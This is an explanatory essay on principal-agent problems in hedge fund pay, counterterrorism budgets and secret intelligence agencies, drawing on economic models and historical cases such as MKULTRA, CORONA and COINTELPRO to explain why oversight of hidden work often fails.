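Hedge funds are private investment funds whose managers typically charge a yearly fee of about 2% of the money they manage, plus 20% of any profit above a benchmark. Foster and Young imagine a man named Oz who has no investment skill and starts a hedge fund with $100 million.

Oz sells about 111 contracts. Each pays its buyer $1 million if the stock market rises by more than a set amount during the year, which has a 10% chance of happening. The contracts sell for their average payout of $100,000, which brings in about $11 million. Oz puts this and the investors' $100 million into government bills that pay 4%. In nine years out of ten, the contracts expire worthless and the fund has about $115.5 million, a return of 15.5%. In the tenth, Oz owes the buyers $111 million and the investors have $4.5 million left.

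On average, the fund earns roughly what the bills alone would have earned. But Oz has a 59% chance of getting through five years without a crash, and the expected fees over those years exceed $19 million. A crash ends the fund, though Oz can start another under a different name.

The same method can imitate any record. Suppose a skilled manager reliably beats the benchmark by 3% a year. An unskilled manager can make a bet that wins 3% with a probability of 1/1.03, or about 97%, and otherwise loses everything. The average gain is zero, because 1.03 × 1/1.03 = 1. As long as the bets keep winning, the two managers have exactly the same returns. The probability of imitating a yearly excess return of α for T years is

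1/(1 + α)^T.

For 3% over ten years, this is 74%. The chance of escaping a crash falls as the imitated record becomes longer or more impressive:

| Yearly return above the benchmark | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

More frequent reports do not help. If investors demand daily returns, the unskilled manager makes a smaller bet each day and still has a 74% chance of lasting ten years. Any contract without penalties that pays the skilled manager a total of M must therefore pay the unskilled one at least 0.74 × M on average.

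Penalties deter skilled managers as well as impostors. Suppose each manager must deposit $1 million and forfeits it if the fund crashes. The skilled manager could have earned an extra $344,000 over the ten years by investing this money privately, so will take the job only for a fee larger than that. At a fee of $344,000, the impostor has a 74% chance of gaining the fee and a 26% chance of losing the deposit, and breaks even on average. Any fee that attracts the skilled manager therefore also attracts an impostor who does not mind risk. Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, the published version of the work, conclude that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers on their returns alone. Postponing bonuses or reclaiming them after losses doesn't solve the problem unless investors can also see what the manager is doing with the money.

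Other economists have looked for ways around this result. Kou (2015) described a contract that separates skilled managers from impostors. The manager puts up a deposit that absorbs the first losses, and investors have the right to be told and to withdraw as soon as returns fall to an agreed level. Such contracts are popular in China. Makarov and Plantin (2015), in *Rewarding Trading Skills Without Inducing Gambling*, study skilled managers who take hidden risks to look even better. They propose long-term contracts in which the payment dates depend on the manager's cumulative performance. These contracts can deter skilled managers from gambling, but they do not overturn the result about impostors.

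### From hedge funds to secret agencies

A secret agency can also take on hidden tail risk, meaning a small chance of a very large loss. Suppose its head moves staff from preventing biological attacks to preventing knife attacks. Knife attacks fall, and the yearly risk of a biological attack rises from 1% to 3%. The chance that ten years pass without a biological attack is still 74%, the same as the impostor's chance of surviving ten years. If none occurs, the agency will have a better record than one that kept its staff where they were. The head may sincerely believe that the biological threat is exaggerated.

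The proof does not apply to secret agencies, because it depends on financial markets in which anyone can buy almost any gamble at a fair price. The head of an agency cannot choose the odds so precisely, and may be unable to reduce knife attacks at all without skill. But an agency's record is easier to imitate than a fund's in one respect. Investors can count their money at the end of the year, while an agency's principals have no such figure, so its head can sometimes manufacture a success by describing a harmless group as a serious plot.

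The remedies investors use are also hard to apply to secret agencies. A right to withdraw money when returns reach an agreed level only helps investors if they have some warning before the money is gone and somewhere else to put it. A biological attack may come without any earlier decline in the agency's record, and the public cannot quickly switch to a rival service for protection. Letting investors see what the manager does with the money is the more promising remedy, but for an agency this means showing secret files to an outsider.

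Most public servants receive a salary rather than a bonus, so they have less reason than Oz to fake a record. There is a theoretical case for this arrangement. In *On the Failures of Bonus Plans*, Lagziel and Lehrer (2015) imagine an investor who promises extra funds to whichever of two firms earns more. Each firm can buy a bond that pays 5% for certain, or one that pays 5.1% with a probability of 60% and otherwise nothing. The second bond pays about 3% on average, but it beats the first 60% of the time, so both firms buy it. An investor who knows the available choices can design a bonus that avoids this, but the only bonus plan that works for every possible set of choices is one that ignores results.

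Threats change at least as much as markets do, which seems to favor flat salaries for the people who guard against them. But Lagziel and Lehrer do not recommend flat pay, because they assume that firms with no stake in their results would have no reason to develop new ideas or gather information, and would almost surely do worse.

Public servants also have careers to protect, and an official promoted for a clean record has much the same incentives as one paid a bonus for it. In *Inducing Leaders to Take Risky Decisions*, Aghion and Jackson (2014) examine when to replace a leader who cannot receive monetary rewards and must decide whether to attempt risky projects with potentially high payoffs. A spy chief deciding whether to approve an operation is in a similar position. If the principal dismisses chiefs for visible failures, a cautious chief can keep the job by approving very few operations.

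The most important objection to all these models is that many officers care about the mission. They might have a stake in preventing a disaster even if they would keep their jobs, because it would distress them, or they might dislike neglecting their work. Suppose an officer would be as distressed by a disaster as by losing $1 million. If care cuts the yearly risk from 2% to 1%, this concern is worth $10,000 a year, enough to offset the gain from shirking in the earlier example without any bonus. If care cuts the risk from 0.2% to 0.1%, the same concern is worth only $1,000 a year. Even sincere concern may therefore be too weak to sustain years of tedious work to prevent a very unlikely disaster.

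Pride in the work is more robust. An officer who would be ashamed to skip a check gains nothing by skipping it, so B and the minimum stake are both zero or less, however rare the disaster is and even if nobody would ever learn of the lapse. Such pride is probably a large part of why secret agencies work as well as they do, since they could hardly pay every officer the premium the formula requires.

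But a principal cannot identify such officers from ten quiet years, for the same reason it cannot identify skilled ones. High rewards may make this harder by attracting people who want the money. Foster and Young warn that large fees attract impostors to hedge funds in this way. Officers devoted to the mission may also neglect the duller parts of the job. Peter Wright, the obsessive MI5 spy-hunter, did not write up his interviews.

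## Why governments overspend on protection that voters can see

Voters cannot write a contract with the head of a security service, so they can only re-elect or dismiss the government that funds it. They must base that decision on what they can see, which includes airport scanners but not informants inside terrorist cells. A government that wants to stay in office therefore has a reason to spend more on scanners and less on informants than would keep voters safest.

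Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror*, modeled this problem as a game among voters, a government and a terrorist organization. The government can spend money on measures that voters observe, each of which protects against one kind of attack, or on general measures that hinder every kind of attack but that voters do not observe. It can also divert money to its own ends, which economists call rent-seeking. The terrorists choose how to attack, and the voters re-elect a government that has provided enough of the measures they observe.

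### Moving to the unguarded target

In a simplified version with invented numbers, the government has $30 million to spend. The terrorists can hijack a plane, bomb a train or attack a crowd, and each attack would do $150 million of damage. Every $1 million spent guarding against one of these methods reduces the damage it would do by $6 million.

If the government spends $9 million on airports, a hijacking would do only $96 million of damage. But terrorists can bomb a train instead and still do $150 million, so the public gains nothing. The government has to guard against all three methods equally, so $1 million of visible protection prevents only $2 million of damage.

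Infiltrating the terrorist group reduces the damage from all three methods. Suppose that spending $x million on infiltration prevents $20√x million of damage. The first $1 million then prevents $20 million of damage, $4 million prevents $40 million, and $25 million prevents $100 million. Beyond $25 million, the next million would prevent more damage if spent at the airports and stations. The best plan is therefore to spend $25 million on infiltration and $5 million on visible protection, which together prevent $110 million of damage.

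### Why voters ask for too much

Suppose the government is indifferent between diverting $1 and preventing $5 of damage. Left alone, it would spend $4 million on infiltration, because up to that point each extra dollar prevents at least $5 of damage, and it would divert the rest. The voters know this, but they can insist only on spending they can see.

| | Visible protection | Infiltration | Diverted | Damage prevented |
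|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan | $5m | $25m | $0 | $110m |
| Voters demand nothing | $0 | $4m | $26m | $40m |
| Voters demand $5m of visible protection | $5m | $4m | $21m | $50m |
| Voters demand $26m of visible protection | $26m | $4m | $0 | $92m |

The voters do best to demand $26 million of visible protection, even though they know this is $21 million too much. If they demanded less, the government would give the difference to its friends instead of spending it on infiltration.

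The government will meet this demand only if it values staying in office enough to give up the money it could otherwise divert. In the example, office must be worth at least $15.6 million to it, which is the $26 million it could have diverted minus the value it places on the extra damage prevented. This minimum value serves the same purpose as the minimum stake did for an agency head. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that voters could make re-election more attractive by demanding less of the government in other areas, such as public goods unrelated to security.

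The distortion disappears if the government cares about damage as much as the voters do, because it would then choose the best plan without being asked, and it grows if the government is greedier. A government indifferent between diverting $1 and preventing $10 of damage would spend only $1 million on infiltration, so the voters would demand $29 million of visible protection and prevent $78 million of damage.

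More methods of attack also make the problem worse. With six methods instead of three, $1 million of visible protection prevents only $1 million of damage, and the best plan would put the whole budget into infiltration. Voters would still demand $26 million of visible protection, so the government would prevent $66 million of damage when it could have prevented about $110 million.

A security measure can be visible without being aimed at one kind of attack, and the reverse, although the model treats the two traits as the same. Undercover air marshals are hidden but protect only aircraft, while a law against financing terrorism is public and hinders attacks of every kind. If enough general measures were visible, voters could demand those instead. The argument about switching targets is also weaker when guards are hidden, since terrorists cannot easily avoid a guard they cannot identify.

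Much of a secret service's work consists of general, hidden measures, so the model implies that voters who distrust their government will underfund its secret services. Voters in the model are right to be suspicious, however, so this result alone does not justify an intelligence chief's request for a bigger budget. The extra money would help only if someone could confirm that it reached the informants.

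### Rewarding the task that can be measured

Schools have a similar problem when they pay teachers according to test scores, because teachers may neglect curiosity and good writing to drill what the test covers. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out how strongly to reward a measured task (task 1) when it competes with an unmeasured one (task 2). The best reward per unit of measured performance is

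α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)].

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the principal of a little more effort on each task. The C terms describe how the burden on the agent grows with effort. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much effort the agent takes away from the unmeasured task for each extra unit on the measured one. The agent's dislike of risk is r, and the noise in the measurement is σ². Higher values of either reduce the reward.

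Suppose an extra hour of test drill is worth 10, an extra hour on writing is worth 15, and each hour of drill displaces half an hour of writing. The net value of an hour of drill is then 10 − 7.5 = 2.5. Even if the test is perfectly accurate, the reward for high scores should be only a quarter of what it would be if drill did not displace writing. If an hour on writing were worth 25, the net value of drill would be −2.5, and the school should penalize high scores.

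The best reward falls to zero when the important task cannot be measured at all. Holmström and Milgrom give the example of a homeowner who hires a builder who will do some work without a bonus. The homeowner can check whether the builder finishes on time but not whether the builder takes care over details, so the homeowner should pay a fixed fee even if the builder does not mind risk.

Voters still have reason to reward visible protection, because in the example above a government facing no demands diverts $26 million and prevents only $40 million of damage. The builder, by contrast, divides the unrewarded hours as the owner wishes. How far a principal should reward visible work therefore depends on what the agent would do unobserved. Rewarding it less is safer with an officer who takes pride in the job than with a minister who wants to pay friends.

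The principal can also restrict what else the agent may do. Holmström and Milgrom argue that such restrictions are most useful when performance is hard to measure. In the counterterrorism example, auditors who could prevent all diversion would solve the problem without having to judge any operations. Even a government that cared little about damage would then choose the best plan, because it could not spend the money on anything else. But this requires auditors who can trace secret spending.

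Another of their remedies is to put easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. The United States already does something like this by assigning airport screening and foreign intelligence to different agencies, so targets set for screeners do not distract spies from their work. But the same politicians, facing the same voters, still divide the money between the two agencies.

### Votes after a hurricane

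Bueno de Mesquita's prediction is hard to test directly because researchers can't easily find out how much governments spend on hidden measures. Spending on natural disasters is public, so researchers can at least study how voters respond to prevention.

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) studied the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, using data from the country's 3,141 counties, except those in Alaska, which does not report votes by county. For each county, they compared the vote for the president's party with disaster damage and with federal spending in the previous three years. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control. They compared each county with itself over time and removed national swings.

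Voters rewarded relief spending, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. An increase in relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points in a county, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

Preparedness was nevertheless a good investment. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1% increase in preparedness spending over two four-year election cycles (about $6.7 million) reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105% (about $49.4 million), a saving of $7.37 for every dollar spent. Including the benefits in later cycles raises the saving to about $15 per dollar, assuming 4% annual interest and 6% annual depreciation.

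Given the statistical uncertainty in the estimate, the first-cycle figure could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13. These figures are also averages, and the next dollar would probably achieve less because governments tend to do the most urgent projects first.

The study gives only partial support to the idea that voters ignored preparedness because they could not see it. Larger projects, which should be easier to notice, won no more votes than small ones. Relief paid to individuals won votes, but collective relief, such as clearing debris, did not, even though people can see a cleared street. Voters may simply like receiving money. Healy and Malhotra had no measure of media coverage, so they could not rule out that voters never heard about the projects.

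They cite airport security as an exception to the neglect of prevention. After the September 11 attacks, the government spent heavily on it, and every passenger could see the result. A disaster can also draw attention to prevention for a while. Experts had been warning about California's levees before Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, and the year after the hurricane, 64% of the state's voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control.

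More recent research suggests that voters care about prevention more than their votes imply. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short 2024; final version 2026) reports two large national surveys of Americans. Most respondents wanted more spending on prevention, even if it meant higher taxes or less money for relief or other programs. They preferred prevention to relief and favored hypothetical candidates who supported prevention. Many brought up prevention before the researchers had mentioned it.

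Survey answers have no consequences for the respondents, who in this case were not a random sample of the population. But Gilens and colleagues also looked at real ballot measures on disaster prevention and found that they were as likely to pass as other measures. The researchers suggest that voters do not reward politicians for prevention partly because they rarely hear about it. Politicians may also misjudge voters. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, a survey experiment with the public and state legislators, found that the public was equally interested in preparedness and relief.

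This explanation fits both sets of results. A survey tells people what a candidate has spent on prevention, and a ballot measure asks them to vote on the spending directly, but in an ordinary election they have to find out about it themselves. Better publicity might therefore fix the problem for flood defenses. A secret service can't publicize most of its prevention work, so voters remain unaware of it.

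Distrust can also reduce spending on prevention, not just shift it to visible measures. In Gailmard and Patty's *Preventing Prevention* (2019), politicians have private information about their motives. Fully rational voters are certain that incumbents spend too little on preventing disasters, yet re-elect them at very high rates. Bueno de Mesquita's voters can at least use visible protection to keep the government from pocketing money, but seeing the spending is less reassuring if it might itself be a cover for corruption.

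### When voters judge by results

Voters may also ignore the measures and judge the government only by whether there was an attack. *The Rule of Law in the Fight against Terrorism* (Dragu and Polborn, 2014) cites research on more than 800 elections in 115 countries between 1968 and 2002. Attacks that caused casualties raised the probability of a change of government by about 20%, compared with 1.3% for attacks that caused none.

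Some defenders of wide executive powers argue that a government that feared the voters would avoid harsh measures if they made terrorism worse. Dragu and Polborn show that such a government may still use them when they are secret, even if it sincerely wants to prevent attacks.

The model includes the communities from which terrorists might come, whose members can report suspicious behavior or discourage extremism. It assumes that harsh policies make them less willing to help. Surveys of Muslims in the United States and Britain support this assumption, since people's willingness to cooperate depended mainly on whether they thought counterterrorism policy was legitimate.

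Suppose the risk of an attack is 40% without protection. Moderate secret measures reduce it by 10 percentage points and harsh ones by 14. Help from the community reduces it by another 15 points if people expect moderate measures, but only by 8 if they expect harsh ones. The risk is then 15% under moderate measures and 18% under harsh ones.

If the community could see which measures the government chose, the government would choose moderate ones. But the community cannot see this, so its help depends on what it expects the government to do. Whatever the community expects, the government can reduce the risk by 4 points by secretly switching to harsh measures, without losing any of the community's help.

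Suppose harsh measures reduce the risk of an attack by 4 percentage points and cost the government the equivalent of $6 million. If avoiding an attack is worth $100 million to the government, the reduction is worth only $4 million, so the government stays moderate. When voters become less forgiving, avoiding an attack becomes worth $200 million and the reduction $8 million, so the government turns to harsh measures. The community anticipates this and helps less, so the voters' demand for more safety raises the risk from 15% to 18%.

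In the general model, p is the probability of an attack, s the severity of the secret measures and i the community's effort. When the government becomes more severe and the community comes to expect it, the probability changes by

dp/ds = ∂p/∂s + (∂p/∂i)(di/ds).

The first term is negative because severity prevents some attacks directly, and the second is positive because severity reduces the community's help. Electoral pressure increases the risk when the second term outweighs the first. This is more likely if the measures achieve little by themselves, if the community's help is valuable, or if its goodwill is easily lost. If harsh measures had reduced the community's contribution only from 15 points to 13, electoral pressure would have lowered the risk in the example to 13%.

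A legal limit can help because it changes what the community expects. In the example, a ban on harsh measures brings the risk back to 15%. The government also benefits, since its expected loss is $30 million under the ban and $42 million without it, including the cost of the harsh measures. Dragu and Polborn prove that such a limit always exists in their model. They also show that stronger electoral pressure cannot increase the risk if the government has to choose the best limit openly and in advance, so the harm comes from its freedom to choose in secret afterwards.

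A government might try to earn a reputation for restraint instead. Dragu and Polborn doubt this would work, because politicians care too much about the next election and secret operations usually take years to come to light. By the time the community learns it was deceived, the people responsible may have left office.

Later work suggests that the effect of elections depends on who is in power. Aksoy, in *Electoral and partisan cycles in counterterrorism*, found that elections are an important influence on how democracies fight domestic terrorism, but that the government's ideology matters too. *The Partisan Politics of Counterterrorism* offers a theoretical reason. In its model, left-wing governments respond more aggressively to threats because they need to convince voters they can be trusted to fight terrorism. An attack damages their reputation but improves that of right-wing governments,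 so fear of losing votes may not give every government the same incentive to prevent one.

Legal limits also have a weakness when the measures are secret. Dragu and Polborn allow for some uncertainty about exactly where the limit lies, but they assume that the government obeys it. If officials can break the limit undetected, the community has little more reason to trust the law than to trust the officials. For the law to earn that trust, someone outside the government's control has to be able and willing to check what the agency is doing.

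## Why overseers with access often do not look

A secret agency's senior managers are allowed to see what it hides from the public, as are a few ministers and the members of certain legislative committees. Joseph and Poznansky's *Secret Innovation* (2024) models a manager who can watch a subordinate perfectly, without expense or effort, and has good reason to suspect that the subordinate is hiding something, but still prefers not to look. Standard principal-agent theory instead predicts that a principal who could watch this easily would always do so, and that the agent would therefore always behave.

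### When a manager is better off not knowing

The model concerns a researcher in a secret agency who has an idea for a new device or technique, and a manager who decides whether the agency will use it. Testing the idea could harm them politically, for example by wasting public money or involving experiments on people who have not consented. Deploying it could also harm them, for example by provoking a rival country. If either step goes wrong, the person who decided on it suffers the full political harm, while the other suffers only a fraction of it, x, for working in the same agency.

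If the manager approves the research, the manager bears its full cost. If the researcher does it secretly, the researcher bears the full cost and the manager bears only a fraction x of it. Only the manager can approve deployment, so the manager always bears the full cost of deployment.

Suppose an idea has a one-in-four chance of passing its test and is worth 100 points to each of them if it passes. The research costs 10 points, deployment costs 80 points, and x is 20%. Nobody would deploy the idea untested.

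The chance of a success is worth 25% × (100 − 80) = 5 points to the manager, who would refuse permission because the research would cost 10 points. The researcher would bear only 16 points of the deployment cost, so the same chance is worth 25% × (100 − 16) = 21 points to the researcher, who goes ahead in secret.

| | Manager's expected gain | Researcher's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| No research | 0 | 0 |
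| Manager approves the research | −5 | 19 |
| Secret research, manager does not look | 3 | 11 |
| Secret research, manager looks and stops it | 0 | −10 |

A manager who looks must either stop the research and gain nothing or take responsibility for it and lose 5 points, while one who does not look can expect to gain 3 points. The manager can guess roughly what is happening, because the researcher would have asked permission for anything the manager was likely to approve, but the manager does not have to act on a guess.

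This happens when the manager's share of the expected cost of the hidden research is smaller than the expected gain from a success. In the example, the share is 2 points and the gain is 5. If x rose to 60%, the share would be 6 points and the manager would look. The researcher would foresee this and drop the idea.

Hiring loyal staff does not solve the problem. The researcher in the example values success and fears scandal exactly as much as the manager does, and they disagree about the research only because the manager would have to answer for the deployment.

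The fraction x is small when other people forgive a manager for not knowing, a protection called plausible deniability. The head of an open department cannot easily claim ignorance of what the staff are doing, but the head of a secret agency can point to the rules that keep information from colleagues. In the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, officials in Ronald Reagan's administration secretly sold weapons to Iran and used some of the money to support rebels in Nicaragua. Reagan avoided some of the worst consequences by saying that subordinates had devised the scheme without his knowledge.

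A researcher could also tell the manager informally and leave no record. But investigators might later notice unusually long meetings or question other staff, so even an unrecorded conversation exposes the manager to some risk. Joseph and Poznansky find that when the potential consequences are serious enough, the researcher still tells the manager nothing.

The model better explains why managers tolerate abuse than why they tolerate shirking, because a manager who ignores a secret experiment may gain a useful device but gains nothing by ignoring an idle officer. In the model, harm to the people experimented on matters only if it bothers the manager or the researcher, or might get them into trouble.

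### Mind control and a spy satellite

In the early 1950s, American officials became convinced that the Soviet Union and China had mastered mind control. In April 1953, CIA director Allen Dulles authorized a program called MKULTRA to catch up, and put the chemist Sidney Gottlieb in charge. Gottlieb's team gave people LSD without telling them. In one operation, sex workers lured people to a safe house in San Francisco, where CIA staff secretly drugged and watched them.

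Dulles set up the program in a way that kept him from learning much about it. He exempted its first $300,000 from financial controls. By one account, he ordered the agency's bookkeepers to pay its bills blindly on the signatures of Gottlieb and one other official. The CIA could do this because it has unvouchered funds, which it can spend without explaining what they are for. In 2001 a senior official at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, said the GAO had no access to some of these accounts and had not actively audited the CIA since the early 1960s.

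Dulles and other managers also passed up a chance to find out more. The team gave LSD to Frank Olson, a civilian employee of the army, without his knowledge. In the following weeks, he fell to his death from a hotel window, reportedly after jumping. Dulles wrote to Gottlieb criticizing his "poor judgment" but did not formally reprimand him, and the internal investigators did not examine the rest of MKULTRA. One senior official had warned that a formal reprimand would dampen the staff's initiative and enthusiasm.

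When MKULTRA became public in the 1970s, the consequences fell mainly on Gottlieb, as the model would predict. He had to testify before Congress, and victims' families later sued. A case against him could go ahead, but not one against Richard Helms, a more senior official who had gone on to run the CIA, because nobody alleged that Helms had been directly involved in the drugging.

The model also predicts that a manager who learns of research too controversial to approve will stop it, but MKULTRA fits this prediction less well. In May 1953, Helms called LSD "dynamite" and said that staff should tell him whenever they intended to use it. After Olson's death, Dulles knew that Gottlieb had given LSD to an unwitting subject, yet the experiments continued. Several CIA managers later said they would have stopped MKULTRA if they had known its full extent, but officials have a reason to say this after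 a scandal. Gottlieb never explained why he kept the worst details from his superiors. Dulles may have cared more about being able to deny that he had approved the experiments than about avoiding a duty to stop them.

Joseph and Poznansky's other main case is CORONA, the first American reconnaissance satellite, where the main political risk was wasting money. The Air Force began the work in the mid-1950s under the name WS-117L. Nobody had yet put a satellite into orbit, and President Eisenhower's administration was trying to cut inessential defense spending and promote the peaceful use of space. Donald Quarles, the secretary of the Air Force, ruled that nobody could build even a mock-up without his approval, then refused to approve a serious development program. The Air Force also reported the details to Congress, so the team could not quietly run a trial.

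Supporters of the satellite then devised a plan called Second Story. The government would announce that it was replacing WS-117L with a scientific satellite, while the CIA secretly revived the spy satellite. Eisenhower insisted that only a handful of people know about the plan, and apparently approved it in a handwritten note on the back of an envelope. The CIA's director was the only government employee who could spend money without producing vouchers, and this almost certainly helped keep Congress from interfering.

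CORONA is good evidence that secrecy can rescue a valuable idea that an open organization has rejected, but it does not isolate the effect of secrecy. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, before the CIA took over the project. Sputnik proved that satellites were possible and made American officials much more anxious to have one. Joseph and Poznansky treat the period after Sputnik as effectively a separate case. CORONA is also not an example of a manager choosing not to look, since Quarles and Eisenhower both knew about the project when Quarles refused it and Eisenhower approved it.

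Joseph and Poznansky expect managers to reject a larger share of ideas after secret research than after open research, because people use secrecy for the ideas that seem least promising. A few of the ideas researched in secret will be major successes. Two or three well-chosen cases cannot show whether these successes are worth the waste and abuse, and nobody outside the agencies has a full list of the failures.

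### When an unverifiable report can be believed

Secret research also gives the researcher a chance to lie about the results. In the example, the researcher bears only 16 points of the cost of deployment, so he or she wants the agency to deploy anything worth more than 16. The manager wants to deploy only what is worth more than 80. If the test suggests that the device is worth 50, the researcher has a reason to exaggerate its value, and the manager cannot check the test result.

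Joseph and Poznansky show that a manager can sometimes solve this problem by choosing the right researcher. Suppose deployment means a loss of 80 points for the manager, who finds a researcher who minds the consequences five times as much. Bearing them in full would mean a loss of 400 points for the researcher, but the researcher bears only 20% of them, a loss of 80 points. Since this equals the manager's loss, the researcher wants to deploy the device exactly when the manager would and has no reason to lie.

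But the chance of a success is also worth only 5 points to this researcher, so they will do the secret research only if it costs them less than 5, whereas it would cost the manager 10. The manager therefore needs someone who cares deeply about the country's interests and very little about the ethics of the experiments. Joseph and Poznansky call such people "unscrupulous patriots". The researcher need not be a perfect match, because a manager can still trust one who would lie about a few unlikely results.

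Gottlieb seems to have been such a person. After nearly a decade of experiments, he concluded that MKULTRA's drugs and techniques were "too unpredictable in their effect on individual human beings" to be useful in operations. This report was stronger evidence than an agency's routine claim of success, because a researcher trying to protect the program would have been unlikely to make it. But his candor did not protect the people he had already drugged. A manager who selects staff for this combination of traits also selects people who are likely to commit abuse.

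This kind of trust is harder to achieve when the agency's job is to prevent attacks. An engineer who exaggerates what a spy plane can do risks being blamed when it crashes, but an officer who exaggerates how many plots the agency has foiled runs much less risk.

### What legislators gain by looking

A legislature could make managers look by holding them responsible for whatever their staff do, which raises x in the model. Joseph and Poznansky suggest two reasons why Congress might choose not to. It may want the inventions too, and be willing to risk some abuse to get them. It may also worry that foreign spies will learn about secret work more easily if more people have to know about it.

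Zegart (2011) interviewed more than 80 current and former intelligence officials, legislators and congressional staff for *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, and they widely agreed that oversight was poor. In 2005 the House Intelligence Committee held 23 hearings, including secret ones, while the Foreign Affairs Committee held 104. From 1985 to 2005, the Senate Intelligence Committee considered an average of six bills a year, compared with 161 for the Banking Committee.

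These are rough measures. A committee responsible for a few agencies will consider fewer bills than one responsible for the banking system. Zegart also acknowledges that the counts leave out informal telephone calls and plans that officials drop because they fear a hearing. But Zegart found that members of the intelligence committees had few of the advantages that help other legislators oversee an agency.

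Members of the intelligence committees tend to have less expertise in their subject than members of other committees. Only two of the 535 members of the Congress that sat in 2009 and 2010 had ever worked for an intelligence agency, whereas a third or more of the members of the armed services committees typically have military experience. Since 1977 the House has limited how long members can serve on its intelligence committee, and the Senate did the same until 2005, while nearly all other committees let members serve indefinitely. Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate committee, said that learning the basics usually took up half of a member's eight years. Members must read classified documents in a secure room, and one staff member estimated that fewer than half of them did.

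Zegart doubts that term limits exist mainly to stop legislators from growing too close to the agencies, as supporters say, since Congress does not impose similar limits on the armed services committees. Term limits also let members move on to committees that do more for their voters. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said that nobody gets a bridge built by serving on the intelligence committee. Morris Fiorina, a political scientist cited in Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016), pointed out in the 1980s that members of Congress gain few votes from the effort they put into oversight. They gain even less from overseeing intelligence, because they can tell voters so little about what they do.

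The intelligence committees also lack control over money. They authorize programs, but the appropriations committees fund them, through defense subcommittees that handle the whole military budget. Senator Kit Bond said the Senate subcommittee usually settled the intelligence budget in about twenty minutes. When an intelligence committee threatens to cut a program, officials can quietly appeal to the appropriators.

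In 2004 Senator John D. Rockefeller publicly objected to a secret satellite program as wasteful and dangerous. The New York Times reported that its cost had risen from $5 billion to $9.5 billion, and that the satellites could take photographs only in daylight and clear weather. The intelligence committee had voted twice to end the program, but the appropriations committees had overruled it. Members of the intelligence committee have less reason to look for problems when other committees can stop them from fixing the ones they find.

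Zegart argues that even if the executive branch immediately told Congress everything about intelligence, oversight would probably not improve much. Briefings are only as useful as the questions legislators know how to ask, and agencies would still have little fear of losing funding. This argument may underrate secrecy, which also causes some of the problems Zegart describes. Even with fuller secret briefings, secrecy would still keep journalists and interest groups from informing legislators, and keep voters from rewarding legislators who do oversight work.

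*Multiple Principals and the (Lack of) Intelligence Oversight* (Gibson 2017) argues that adding overseers can make oversight worse, because each hopes that another will do the work. Suppose an overseer loses 2 points by inspecting, and every overseer gains 3 points if anyone inspects. A single overseer would always inspect. With two overseers who cannot coordinate, each does equally well by inspecting or waiting if the other inspects a third of the time. If both inspect at that rate, nobody inspects 44% of the time. With five overseers, the equivalent rate falls to just under 10% each, and nobody inspects 60% of the time.

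An agency with many overseers can also choose the one most likely to give the answer it wants. About 108 congressional committees and subcommittees oversee the Department of Homeland Security. Paul Rosenzweig, a former official there, told Gibson that having so many overseers had made the department more independent, although answering them all took an immense amount of time.

Gibson also discusses the secret court that approves surveillance warrants. By one count, it approved more than 35,000 applications between 1979 and 2013 and denied 12. Critics called it a rubber stamp. Timothy Edgar, a former White House privacy official, replied that the court approved so many applications because Justice Department lawyers had already examined them rigorously. The approval rate does not show who is right, because it would be high whether the lawyers were strict or the judges were lax.

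The failure was clearer when the Justice Department's internal watchdog did not investigate complaints from the court's judges that officials had misled them about the NSA's surveillance. Gibson suggests that the watchdog may have expected others to deal with the complaints. This is plausible, but the watchdog may instead have been short of resources or reluctant to investigate colleagues.

### Waiting for someone to complain

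A more favorable explanation for why legislators rarely inspect agencies is that waiting for complaints can be more efficient. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished "police patrols", in which Congress routinely inspects agencies, from "fire alarms", in which it waits for citizens or interest groups to complain. If a benefits office stops sending payments, the people who depend on them will notice sooner than a committee would, and legislators can spend their time on cases in which someone has been harmed.

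Fire alarms work only if the victims know they have been harmed and who harmed them. From 1956 to 1971, the FBI ran secret operations against American political groups under the name COINTELPRO. Its targets included the Communist Party, the Ku Klux Klan, student protesters and the nonviolent civil rights group led by Martin Luther King. A Senate committee chaired by Frank Church investigated in 1975 and 1976. According to the Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976), a staff report based on more than 20,000 pages of FBI documents, the Bureau approved 2,370 separate actions.

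FBI agents sent anonymous letters accusing people of infidelity, pressed employers to fire them, and falsely labeled members of violent groups as police informers. A woman who received such a letter about her husband could not complain to Congress about the FBI, because she did not know who had written it. In April 1976, the Justice Department announced a program to notify the victims (House Committee on Government Operations, *Justice Department Internal Investigation Policies*, 1977), about five years after the operations had ended.

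Police-patrol oversight could have uncovered COINTELPRO much earlier. The Church Committee found that the FBI was tightly supervised and put virtually everything in writing. The FBI produced documents indicating that it had given several attorneys general, presidential advisers and members of a House appropriations subcommittee some notice of its operations against communists and the Klan, and had told the Cabinet about the operations against communists in 1958. These notices were usually indirect and omitted the most dangerous techniques. But the committee found no record that any of the officials had asked to know more, and the FBI took their silence as permission to continue.

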